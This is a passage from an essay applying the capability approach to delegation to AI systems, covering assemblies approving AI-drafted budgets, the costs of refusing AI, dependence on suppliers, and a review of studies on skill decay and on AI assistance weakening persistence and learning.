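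Part of the objection rests on the word "functioning", but Vallentyne notes that this also covers states such as being well nourished. The objection to "capability" is more serious, because being able to be nourished sounds like something a person brings about. Vallentyne distinguishes control freedom, which covers what a person can bring about or influence by her own will, from effective freedom, which also covers what nature and other people will do for her. A woman in a temporary coma cannot control whether she is fed, but she has the effective freedom to be nourished if others are disposed to feed her through a drip. Vallentyne argues that justice must take account of this, since she is clearly better off than a patient whom nobody will feed. He admits that calling such prospects freedoms is misleading.

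Begon replied to Cohen in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (2016) by separating the aims of policy from the measure of how well a life goes. She accepts that people can benefit passively, but this does not mean that governments should be content to deliver benefits to people who have no say in them, so capabilities may still be the right aim for policy. In her 2017 paper, Begon proposes that the capabilities governments secure should be opportunities to control central areas of life rather than to perform particular functionings, because some people do not value those functionings or cannot perform them. On this view, a worker needs control over her working life, and it matters little whether she gets it by reading contracts or by telling an AI service what terms she will accept.

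Cohen's examples are a good reply to the view that only activity matters in a life. They do not refute Mill or Hurka, who could agree that the baby benefits from being fed and still say that an adult who received every benefit that way would be missing something.

### Leaving nearly everything unused

Nobody has time to use all her abilities. A woman who can play the violin, speak Portuguese and mend a roof spends most of her day doing none of these things. It is hard to believe that she would make her life worse by learning Greek and then never having occasion to speak it, but she would if leaving an ability unused were bad in itself. So the members in case 2 are not badly off merely because they have an ability they don't use. The town might still have a different kind of reason to want them to write a budget now and then, such as keeping them in practice.

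It is more plausible that something is wrong if a person uses hardly any of her abilities, though it depends on which ones she still uses. Suppose two neighbours, Anna and Ben, have kept all their skills but have AI systems do their jobs, paperwork and housework. Ben decides what he wants from the systems, looks at the results and sometimes changes his mind. He spends the time he saves on his children and a choir. Anna lets the systems decide what she eats, whom she sees and how she spends her weeks. She is healthy and content, and she could take over any of these decisions tomorrow.

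Anna and Ben may leave a similar number of skills unused, but the arguments for exercise apply mainly to Anna. She decides very little of her own conduct, which is Mill's complaint, and she is not very free on Taylor's exercise concept because she does not direct her life. Her days also give her few occasions to exercise justice, generosity or good judgement, so Aristotle would not have called her happy. None of these arguments gives Ben a reason to go back to doing his own paperwork. Hurka might say that Ben has lost something if his old job was harder than anything he does now, though the choir and the children could make up for it.

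Even Anna's case is open to dispute. Someone who thinks that only experience matters will see nothing wrong with her life, since she is content. Others value obedience more than self-direction. In *On Liberty*, Mill attacks the Calvinist view, as he understood it, that all the good people are capable of lies in obeying God. Someone who held that view would not accept that Anna's life is bad because she decides so little of it, though they might well object to whom she obeys. Such disagreements are why Nussbaum does not want governments to promote functionings, and they are unlikely to go away. Still, those who think it matters how people live, and not only how they feel, have good reason to prefer Ben's life to Anna's.

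Ben could come to live as Anna does without ever deciding to. He might let the systems choose his meals this week and his holidays next month, and no single decision he gave up would matter much by itself. Mill holds that people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much they decide, so his view gives Ben no particular point at which to stop.

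## When does an option that people still hold stop being a real one?

So far we have stipulated that Anna, who lets AI systems decide nearly everything in her life, could take those decisions back tomorrow, and that the assembly members in case 2 could write a budget if they wanted to. In a real town, somebody would have to find out whether such claims were true. The charter wouldn't show this, because it gives members the same right to reject the draft in case 4, where nobody could write another.

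London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's model to people whose lives AI systems affect, and their version shows much of what a person needs besides permission. Besides the goods and skills that Sen's model already covers, it has a separate term for the norms and infrastructure of her society. At the moment of choice she can pick from the goods within her reach and the ways of using them, but she has to take her skills and her society as they are. If we add how she sees her own options, there are four conditions for an assembly that could really replace a draft:

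1. The members have the skill to write a budget.
2. They can get the tools, time and information that the work needs.
3. Refusing the AI system's draft does not cost them too much.
4. They can see writing a budget as something that they themselves might do.

### Skill, tools and time

We need a standard for how well the members must be able to write a budget, since anyone can write figures under headings. It seems reasonable to ask whether they could write one that they would prefer to whatever else was on offer, in some situation that might plausibly arise. The skill they need depends on the situation. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, a rough budget is better than none. If they want to spend less on roads and more on schools, their budget has to be good enough for the change of priorities to outweigh their mistakes. Requiring only a budget that the law accepts would be too lenient, and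 requiring one as good as the system's would be too strict, since the ability to write a slightly worse one is still useful when the system fails.

An assembly that knows how to write a budget may still not have time to replace a draft it is given. Suppose the draft arrives on 1 March, the charter requires the members to adopt a budget by 31 March, and they need ten weeks to write one. They can't finish a replacement if they start after reading the draft. They would have had to start in January, before they knew whether they would need one.

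The same goes for information. London and Heidari count a good as accessible to a person if she can use what she already has to get it, as she can use money to buy something. The town may own its accounts but store them in a format that only the supplier's software can read. By this definition, the accounts are accessible to members only if they can get a readable copy before the deadline.

Designers of AI systems can easily overlook such conditions. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose judging an AI tool by asking which conversion factors its designers assume that users have. They apply this question to an American health-risk algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used health care spending to estimate how ill people were. That works only for people who have access to care, and the algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier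 than equally sick White patients. The makers of a budget system might similarly point to a "reject" button as proof that the town is still in charge. Ratti and Graves would ask what the members need for the button to be useful to them.

### The cost of refusing

Robeyns compares two groups of women who live near a city where women can get jobs. In one group's community, the men aggressively teach girls and women that their place is in the home. These women are as able to commute as the others, but they would need much more courage to take a job and would face worse consequences for it. Robeyns concludes that they have a much smaller capability to work in the city, and that if the burdens are excessive the capability may be "virtually nonexistent". She draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's (2003) distinction between options that are hard to take and options that carry a penalty.

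Refusing AI can become very costly even if no one intends to punish those who refuse. Suppose a translator earned $240 a day by translating 2,000 words at 12 cents a word. With an AI system, a translator can finish 6,000 words a day. Once most translators use one, the price falls to 4 cents a word, so they earn $240 again. A translator who still works unaided now earns $80. She has the same skill, dictionaries and legal rights as before. But if she needs $100 a day to live on, she can translate unaided only in her spare time, not for a living.

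Robeyns doesn't say how high a cost has to be to count as excessive. London and Heidari's concept of real freedom could supply a limit, although they use it for another purpose. They define a person's real freedom, *Q*\*, as the part of her capability set *Q* that keeps her above a minimum level in all of Nussbaum's central capabilities. Working unaided for $80 a day is in the translator's *Q* but not in her *Q*\*, because she could not pay for food and rent. By this standard, a rich lawyer who would lose half his income by refusing AI still has a real option to refuse, because he could still live decently, though it may seem harsh to call a loss of that size bearable.

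This limit also explains why the same refusal can be a real option for one person but not another. Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers*, argues that workers who fear being replaced by AI are more likely to accept worse pay and conditions, even if they are never replaced. She suggests that if AI paid for a basic income or a four-day week, people could refuse work that does nothing for their capabilities. A basic income would also give the translator back her option, without changing her skills or the price of translation.

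The assembly faces similar obstacles. If its members wrote their own budget, road repairs might start ten weeks late, and the town might miss the deadline for a regional grant. If the grant were small, they could still choose to do so, though the town might lose money. If the grant paid for the only school, hardly any assembly would take that risk, however skilled its members were. The region could remove the risk by moving the deadline, but writing the budget would still take the members ten weeks.

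The translator's price fell because of what thousands of other translators did. Robeyns notes that one person's capability often depends on other people's choices. A child is safe from measles only if enough other families vaccinate. She also describes collective capabilities, which people can secure only by acting as a group, as campaigners for the vote did. Working unaided for a decent wage may now be one of these. The option to reject the town's draft budget certainly is, since a member needs a majority to agree with her.

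### Wants that shrink to fit

A person may also have an option without realising it. Someone who joined the assembly last year and has only seen the system's drafts might assume that people can't write town budgets. A colleague who used to write them could quickly correct her.

Someone who has stopped wanting the option is a harder case. An adaptive preference is, roughly, a want that has shrunk to fit what seems available. The political theorist Jon Elster (1983) described one kind using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, because it is painful to want something one cannot have. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes a woman who thought her husband's abuse was painful and bad, but also part of women's lot. It did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. Nussbaum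 thinks that a preference to put up with abuse should not count in social policy the way a preference for protecting one's body does.

Suppose the members lost the ability to write budgets ten years ago and have since come to see budgeting as tedious work that no sensible person would want. This resembles Elster's fox. But the philosopher Serene Khader (2011), whose definition Robeyns quotes, says a preference is adaptive only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in better ones. People can flourish while finding budgets dull, so by Khader's definition most preferences for delegation are not adaptive, even those that people formed because they had lost an ability. Anna's preference might be adaptive if basic flourishing includes directing one's own life.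 Nussbaum thinks it does, since practical reason is on her list.

Some evidence suggests that past disadvantage affects which options people use. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a cohort of British people born in 1970, which found that earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education did so. But David Clark (2009) found only limited support for claims about adaptation in research on development. Khader also warns observers against mistaking an outside constraint, or a sensible trade-off, for a fault in someone's preferences. For example, a woman who never reads her contracts may not have time to because she is raising three children.

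Adapting one's wants does not make an unavailable option real. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, repeats Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom were only getting what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit concludes that a person is free to choose between two things only if she would get whichever one she preferred. So the members who find budgets tedious have the option only if they would get their own budget if they wanted one. Their lack of interest does not show whether they would, and it makes it less likely that anyone will find out.

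Adaptation also causes trouble for London and Heidari's test of whether an AI system treats people acceptably. They propose two necessary conditions. First, it must leave a person some way of living above the minimum in every central capability, so *Q*\* must not become empty. Second, for each of the best lives open to her before, she must still be able to live one that is at least as good by her own considered values. Let *v* score a life separately on each of her goals, and let *M* be the set of lives in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats. If the system changes her capability set from *Q* to *Q*′, the second condition is that

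for every *b* in *M* there is some *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*),

where ≥ means at least as good on every goal. This extends elementary evaluation to people with several goals that they can't trade off on a single scale. Like elementary evaluation, it ignores options that a person would have no reason to take. An AI system that left the members unable to write budgets would satisfy both conditions if its drafts stayed good and none of them cared about doing the work. A member who loved writing budgets would have a complaint.

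London and Heidari assume that *v* stays the same, and leave changes in people's values to later work. This assumption matters a lot over twenty years. Suppose this member stops writing budgets when the system arrives, although she still can, and after ten years she no longer cares about writing them. If she then loses the ability, she loses nothing she now values, so neither step violates the second condition. Losing the ability in the first year, when she still cared, would have violated it. An assessor could use her original values throughout, but people often change their minds for good reasons. Khader would ask whether she would have lost interest if she had kept writing budgets, and it's not clear how anyone could tell.

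### Ability that exists only with AI

In case 3, the members can replace the draft only with the help of another AI system. There is a good argument that this is a full capability, since people who need spectacles to read can read. A town that needs an accountant to write its budget can still produce a budget, and the accountant needs a spreadsheet. It is hard to find a complicated task that anyone does with no outside help, so when we call an ability "unaided" we have to say which aid is missing.

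AI can also give people abilities that they would otherwise lose or never have. London and Heidari describe an older adult in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it hard to plan meals, keep to a budget and remember what is in the cupboard. An AI system that helps with the planning, shopping and cooking could let her stay independent. They treat the system as a resource, and hold that choosing whether to help someone by giving her resources, improving her own abilities or changing her society is always an ethical question. Similarly, a blind man whose phone reads his letters aloud can deal with his post in private.

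Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, quotes Nussbaum's observation that, until recently, people assumed that anyone blind or deaf could not do many kinds of job. They mistook obstacles created by social arrangements for natural ones. If we insist on unaided ability, we risk making the same mistake, because we tend not to notice the aids that everybody uses.

Pettit also defends Sen's view that a person can be free without making the choice or doing the work herself, as long as her preference determines what happens. For example, doctors may respect an unconscious patient's wish to avoid a treatment. But her preference has to be the reason for the result, so it is not enough that she happens to get what she would have wanted.

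The members in case 3 therefore need to be able to read a budget, though not to write one. If they ask the second system for a budget that gives more to schools, they have to know enough to say what they want and to check whether the new draft provides it. Otherwise they might approve a draft that moves money into a fund labelled "education" but spends it on parking.

They also need the second system to work when the first does not. Robeyns calls this the robustness of a capability. Suppose each system would write a bad budget in 10 years out of 100. If their failures are unrelated, the second system will write a good budget in about 9 of the 10 years when the first writes a bad one. But two AI systems may use the same model, or rely on the same mistaken forecast of tax revenue. If 8 of their bad years coincide, the second system can help in only 2 of the 10 years when the members need it.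 It would still write a good budget in 90 years out of 100, but the members' capability to replace a bad draft with a good one would have a robustness of only 20%.

Wolff and de-Shalit's argument about secure functionings also applies here. A town that has the second system today may still be badly off if it can't count on having it in five years. London and Heidari similarly argue that once someone relies on an AI system for things that are critical to her life, its faults can do her serious harm, so even an apparently minor system may need to meet high standards. The older woman who relies on one for her meals is better off with it, but a fault could now leave her without food she would once have bought herself.

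Unaided ability can also fail. The former accountant in the assembly may fall ill in March, and a well-maintained AI system could easily be more reliable than she is. If the town cares only about how likely it is to get a good budget, it should compare the probabilities and sometimes prefer the AI system.

### Help that someone else can withdraw

Pettit argues that it matters whether an option depends on someone else's favour, as well as how probable it is. He imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to spend his income on his very poor subjects. The ruler gives them food, hires excellent teachers and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. They may use these services or not, and he will very probably go on providing them. Pettit says that the subjects have good prospects of functioning but not the capability, because they have all this only by the ruler's favour.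 In a second version, they can improve their prospects by flattering him and his family. Pettit thinks most of us find this flattery repellent, even if the subjects live well by it.

We can compare the ruler to an AI supplier that can change its prices, restrict what its system will do, or shut it down. If Pettit is right, a town that can write budgets only with such a system doesn't have the capability to write them, however unlikely the supplier is to withdraw the system. He expects few people to deny that a ruler's gifts improve people's lives much less when those people depend on the ruler's favour. Cohen comes close to denying this, since he holds that a person has access to whatever she actually has, however she came to have it.

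Qizilbash recounts Sen's reply to Pettit, which describes a disabled woman in three situations. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, kind volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, she can do so because she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's view, she is free only in the third. Sen thinks this misses how much the volunteers do for her, since she couldn't go out without them. He therefore wants to keep capability separate from Pettit's kind of freedom, which concerns whether a person is subject to someone else's will.

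Sen seems right that an option can be real today even if someone else could remove it tomorrow. Otherwise, many ordinary options, such as getting a lift to work from a neighbour, would not be real. But Pettit is right that a list of today's options leaves out whether someone else has the power to remove them. Qizilbash suggests that the capability approach can account for this by counting self-respect as another functioning. If relying on volunteers damages the woman's self-respect, she has more capabilities with servants than with volunteers, even though she can go out in either case. This works less well for the town, because a supplier that an assembly depends on entirely would have power over it even if nobody felt humiliated.

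How much power a supplier has over a user depends on the terms of supply. In an earlier book, Pettit wrote that someone who desperately needs a particular person's help will put up with petty interference and do whatever they can to placate that person. A man who needs spectacles does not have to placate his optician, because he can go to another, and no optician can switch off the pair he is wearing. If he rents an AI service from its only supplier, he has no other supplier to go to, and the service can be switched off. The supplier could double the price or decline to help with a certain kind of letter, and he would have to accept this or do without.

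Pettit accepts some dependence on others, and he allows that independence of their favour comes in degrees. He describes several ways citizens can control a government without running it. Officials may fear the public's reaction, campaigners may act on people's behalf, and regulations may make those in power suffer when the people they govern do. A town could get similar protection against its supplier from a long contract with penalties, a law requiring notice before a service closes, a rival that could take over within the month, or a copy of the system on its own computers. With several such protections, the supplier would be more like the servants than the volunteers, and it would be reasonable to say that the members in case 3 can replace the draft. If the supplier could end the service at will and the town had nowhere else to go, the members would have the option for now, but it would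 be a mistake to plan as though they would keep it.

### Inferring an ability from a record of approvals

If an assembly has approved every draft for twenty years, we can't tell from its record whether it could have written a budget itself. Robeyns describes a similar difficulty for a welfare state that requires residents to learn the main local language. The state would have to distinguish residents who could learn the language but don't from those who can't, which she admits is sometimes very hard.

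Robeyns quotes Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt (2016), who distinguish three situations that researchers face when they try to infer capabilities from outcomes.

- All the difference in outcomes may reasonably be due to capability. Assault is their example, since it would be odd to explain a person's being assaulted by her preferences.
- Preferences may explain part of the difference, but policymakers may be able to assume that capability explains all of it.
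- Researchers may need further evidence to tell whether capability explains the difference.

Abilities people have handed over to AI systems usually belong in the last group, because a good system gives able people a reason not to act. Comparing groups of people doesn't help much either. Robeyns has argued that if one group achieves less than another, we should infer that it has less capability unless its members have a plausible reason to choose differently. People with an AI system have an obvious reason to choose differently from people without one.

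Even so, a long absence of some functioning can be a sign that people have lost the capability. How strong a sign it is depends on how often able people would have acted. Suppose that half of all assemblies can write a budget and half cannot, that those who can't never reject a draft, and that those who can reject one in 5% of years. The chance that an able assembly goes twenty years without a rejection is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After twenty years of approvals, the probability that an assembly is able has therefore fallen from 50% to

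0.36 / (0.36 + 1) ≈ 26%.

If the drafts were so good that an able assembly rejected one in only 0.1% of years, about 98% of able assemblies would go twenty years without a rejection. Seeing no rejection in that time would lower the probability that an assembly is able only to 49.5%. So the better the system's drafts are, the less we can learn from the absence of rejections.

The town could find out more through an unaided trial, switching off its AI systems one spring and asking the members to write the budget themselves. A good budget would show that those members had the skill, given that much notice and those staff. It would not show how often they would succeed, since an assembly with an even chance of failure would pass half the time. Nor would it show that they could do it in an emergency, or that their successors could. The trial would also give the members practice, so they might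 be more able afterwards than before.

A failed trial would be just as easy to misread. The members in case 3 would fail because the town had taken away the second system, on which their ability depends. To test them fairly, the town would let them use it, and perhaps plant some serious errors in its draft to see whether they noticed. Others might fail in March but succeed by June after some study. They would be unable to replace this year's draft, but might well be able to replace next year's if they began early enough.

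The town would also learn little about the other conditions from a trial of skill. For the test, the region might extend the grant deadline and the supplier might hand over the accounts in a readable format, but they might not do so in a real dispute. The town would learn more about those obstacles by reading the grant rules and the supplier's contract. A trial also wouldn't show whether the members see writing a budget as something they might do, because somebody has already told them to write one. To learn that, the town would have to ask them or watch what they do when a draft is bad.

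## Do unused abilities fade, and does reliance on AI speed the loss?

An assembly member who writes a good budget in an unaided trial shows that she can do it at the time. If she then goes back to approving the AI system's drafts, the result becomes a poorer guide to her ability every year, because people get worse at things they don't do. Rutger Claassen (2014) remarks in *Capability Paternalism* that capabilities need retraining. The value of her skill as a fallback depends on how fast it fades and on whether she could relearn budgeting in, say, three weeks or would have to start from nothing.

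### A simple model of fading

Suppose that a person's ability at some task is 1 when she is in full practice and 0 when she can't do it at all. Each year she loses a share *d* of her ability and gains some back by practising. If *p* is the amount of practice she does, with full practice also equal to 1, then

next year's ability = (1 − *d*) × this year's ability + *d* × *p*.

The model is only an illustration, and the value of 0.2 used here for *d* is invented. Someone in full practice stays at 1, since 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Someone who stops practising falls to 0.8 after one year and 0.33 after five. Someone who keeps up a tenth of full practice is only slightly better off after five years, at 0.39, but her ability eventually settles at 0.1 instead of falling towards zero. With a fixed amount of practice, ability settles at *p*, and *d* affects only how quickly it gets there.

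AI affects *p* because a woman who hands half of her contracts to an AI service gets half as much practice at reading them. If she always reads the other half herself, her ability settles at 0.5. But people are more likely to hand over a task that they do badly. Suppose the share of contracts she reads is proportional to her ability, so that she reads half when her ability is 1 and a quarter when it is 0.5. Her ability then falls by a tenth every year. After twenty years it is 0.12, compared with 0.51 if she had kept reading half, and it keeps falling towards zero.

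*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses fair confidence that successful delegation leads to more delegation. It expresses much less confidence that people end up lastingly disempowered, since the result may be ordinary and useful offloading.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), the philosopher Avigail Ferdman describes another way that a loss of skill could lead to further loss. ("Deskilling" is a fall in what people can do unaided, caused by losing occasions to do it.) Ferdman argues that people learn to value a skill as they get good at it, usually from mentors who already value it. Someone who has learned a skill only shallowly can't yet appreciate mastery of it, so she has little wish to practise. In the model, *p* would then fall because she cares less, even if the AI service got no better.

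The model leaves out several things that would slow the loss. It treats a person with thirty years' experience like one with three months', and it counts an hour spent on a difficult budget the same as an hour spent on an easy one. Its most important omission is relearning savings, the time saved when learning something for a second time. Suppose a member took 100 hours to learn budgeting and, after many years without practice, needs 30 hours to get back to her old standard, a saving of 70%. The model might put her ability at 0.1, which may fairly describe how she would do if asked for a budget this afternoon. But after 30 hours of relearning she could write one to her old standard, while a colleague who had never learned would need 100 hours.

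In *Memory*, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885) measured savings, meaning how much less time he needed to relearn lists of nonsense syllables than to learn them the first time. After a month, he still saved about a fifth of the time, even though meaningless lists are easy to forget.

*The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a similar model with a much faster loss. Each day, a person delegates a share *d* of a skill and deliberately practises a share *g*. With 3% delegation and 1% practice, her ability settles at about 25% of its peak, and with 2% practice, below half. Both figures fit the formula *g*/(*g* + *d*), which gives 25% and 40%. If her ability changes by these shares every day, it falls to 27% within ninety days in the first case. Such a rapid loss is hard to believe for most skills that people have used for years. The post describes the model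 as deliberately simplified, and its rates as less certain than the direction of the trend.

The two models also differ on what causes the loss. In the forum post's model, delegation itself erodes a skill, so a person who neither practises nor delegates never loses her ability. In the simpler model, only missing practice matters, so a woman who gives all her contracts to an AI service loses her skill exactly as fast as one who has no contracts to read. If the simpler model is right, AI can speed the loss only by taking away occasions to practise. If delegation has a further effect, such as making people less willing to try, a person who relies on AI could end up less able than one who stopped doing the task altogether.

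### What people keep without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then not used it. Less than a day after training, people performed about 0.1 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. After more than a year, they performed 1.4 standard deviations worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person by then does worse than about 92% of people did when they finished training. Skills faded less for physical tasks than for mental ones, and less for tasks that depend on speed than for those that depend on accuracy.

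These are large losses of abilities that people really had. But in much of this research, people learned a new task and were tested again weeks or months later, so the results are a better guide to what happens to a recent trainee than to an accountant with twenty years in the job. Average test scores also don't show how quickly people could have recovered their abilities.

Harry Bahrick's *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984) covers much longer periods. He tested more than 700 people on Spanish they had studied at school or college up to fifty years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, stayed roughly level for as long as thirty years, and then declined again. People who had studied Spanish for longer and got better grades kept more of it, even decades later. Bahrick compared different people at each interval instead of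 following the same ones, so he had to estimate statistically how much each had known at the start.

The simple model fails badly here, because with *d* = 0.2 and no practice it leaves about 0.1% of an ability after thirty years. A better model would let ability fall towards a floor that depends on how well the person first learned. With a floor of 0.4, for example, someone who stopped practising would still have 0.60 after five years. Remembering vocabulary is different from holding a conversation, and Bahrick's participants were better at recognising words than recalling them. A retired budget writer might similarly recognise a bad budget long after she could no longer write a good one. Recognising bad budgets would be the more useful ability to keep for an assembly that mainly needs to check drafts.

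Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because automation does much of their job every day. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) watched 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly by hand and scan their instruments well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

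Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not tell whether the pilots had once been better at these skills. They also did not test whether lost skills could be recovered. Still, the pattern fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, and most of the work people now hand to AI is mental.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. Perhaps the others kept in practice by following what the autopilot was doing, or perhaps pilots with a better grasp of navigation find it easier to pay attention. If following along keeps people in practice, an assembly member who works through each draft budget and asks why the figures changed may keep much of her skill without ever writing one.

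*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates how fast unused skills fade, but its rates are not very persuasive. It fits a forgetting rate to evidence from four fields and gets values from 0.002 to 0.047 a month, a range of about 25 to 1. The rate for pilots is 0.002 a month, or about 2% of a skill lost in a year. For finding one's way without satellite navigation it is 0.01 a month, or about 11% a year. Each rate is just the value that reproduces one reported decline. For navigation, that decline is a 30% loss of skill, which the paper derives from a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of GPS and their spatial memory. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, so it can't establish that anyone lost 30% of a skill. The invented *d* of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.019 a month, which is well inside the paper's range, but so are a great many other values.

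### Help that leaves people less able

A trial in nursing homes gives some reason to think that help can harm an ability beyond taking away practice. In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Jerome Avorn and Ellen Langer (1982) randomly divided 72 residents into three groups and tested them on a simple jigsaw puzzle. One group had sessions with help on the puzzle, another had sessions with encouragement but no help, and the third had no sessions. The residents who got only encouragement improved, while those who got help did worse afterwards than at the start.

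Lack of practice is a poor explanation for this. The helped residents spent more time with the puzzle than residents who had no sessions, and people don't forget how to do a jigsaw puzzle because someone else places some of the pieces. Langer had argued in earlier work that being helped may lead people to conclude they can't manage alone. If that happened here, the residents still had the ability but used it less during the test. The trial ended too soon to show whether they recovered once the help stopped.

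Care staff may also encourage dependence without meaning to. In *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996), the psychologist Margret Baltes described how nursing home staff tended to respond when residents needed help washing or dressing, and to pay little attention when residents managed by themselves. This gives a lonely resident a good reason to rely on staff for things she can still do. If she stopped dressing herself for long enough, she could lose the strength or the habit she needs to do it.

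These findings probably don't apply directly to AI. A nurse who buttons a man's shirt has apparently judged that he can't do it, whereas an AI service will write a letter for anyone who asks. But a person who compares her own letter with the one the service wrote may still reach the discouraging conclusion that she can't do it herself.

### Ten minutes with an AI assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief help from AI has a similar effect. The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other had no AI. The assistant had already been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy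 the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
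| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in Experiment 2 was small enough to be due to chance.

Experiment 1 exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the assistant. This removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, so those left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions to begin with. In Experiment 2, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

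Nobody loses the ability to subtract fractions in ten minutes, but the people without AI had just solved a series of fraction problems by themselves, and this practice may have improved their skill while the others learned less. People who had got used to instant answers may also have been less willing to work. They skipped more problems, which suggests that some were. But even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment (9 points out of 17, 3 out of 6 and 7 out of 13).

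How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. In Experiment 2, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people without AI. This doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who had it but said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the group that never had it. Neither group got any help from AI, so the difference must come from the kind of people who turn down an assistant, or from chance. The people who asked for hints may also have been more determined from the start, although all the groups did about equally well on the easy problems beforehand.

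Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up sooner. When an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect the task to take less time, so working alone feels slower than it used to. And people who never struggle with a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. In either case, a person could delegate more and more before she lost any ability, and her skill would fade later because she had stopped practising.

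Other research has not always found that using AI weakens skills. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also didn't include a group that spent the ten minutes on something else, so their experiments show that people do worse after using AI than after practising alone, but not whether using AI is worse than not doing the task at all.

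### Abilities that people never acquired

Several of the best-known experiments on AI concern people who are learning something new. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skills. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got 48% better grades in practice, but in an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Giving another group a version that offered hints instead of solutions removed most of the harm.

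These students did worse at material they were still learning, probably because they learned less of it. Scoring lower than other students doesn't show that they lost an ability they had before. The exam also doesn't show whether they caught up later, for example by practising without AI for a few weeks.

The same is true of the programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

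The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors was an important part of learning.

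Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people using the assistant. The four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. Groups this small are weak evidence, and people chose their own way of working, as in the fractions experiments. Still, the important difference may be whether people try to understand the work.

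Tom Smykowski, quoted by the software developers' news site InfoQ (2026), objects that this experiment measured how people learn unfamiliar things, not how AI affects programmers in general. He is right, and Shen and Tamkin present it as a study of skill formation. None of the participants already knew how to use Trio, so the experiment could not show whether people lose that ability. Shen and Tamkin list the study's length as a limitation, because people normally build skills over months or years and the participants had about an hour.

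Some studies have run for longer, but they are hard to interpret. InfoQ describes a ten-week study in which Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič (2024) followed 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. InfoQ calls its result nearly identical to Shen and Tamkin's. Students who used AI more to write and correct code got lower final grades, while using it for explanations had no significant negative association with grades. But students who find a course difficult are more likely to ask AI for finished code, so their grades might have been low anyway. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates showed lasting deficits after AI-assisted coursework. This is better evidence that the harm to learning can outlast a single session, but as in the React study, the students were learning the material for the first time.

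AI can also help people acquire abilities. Riva and colleagues searched deliberately for such results and found several:

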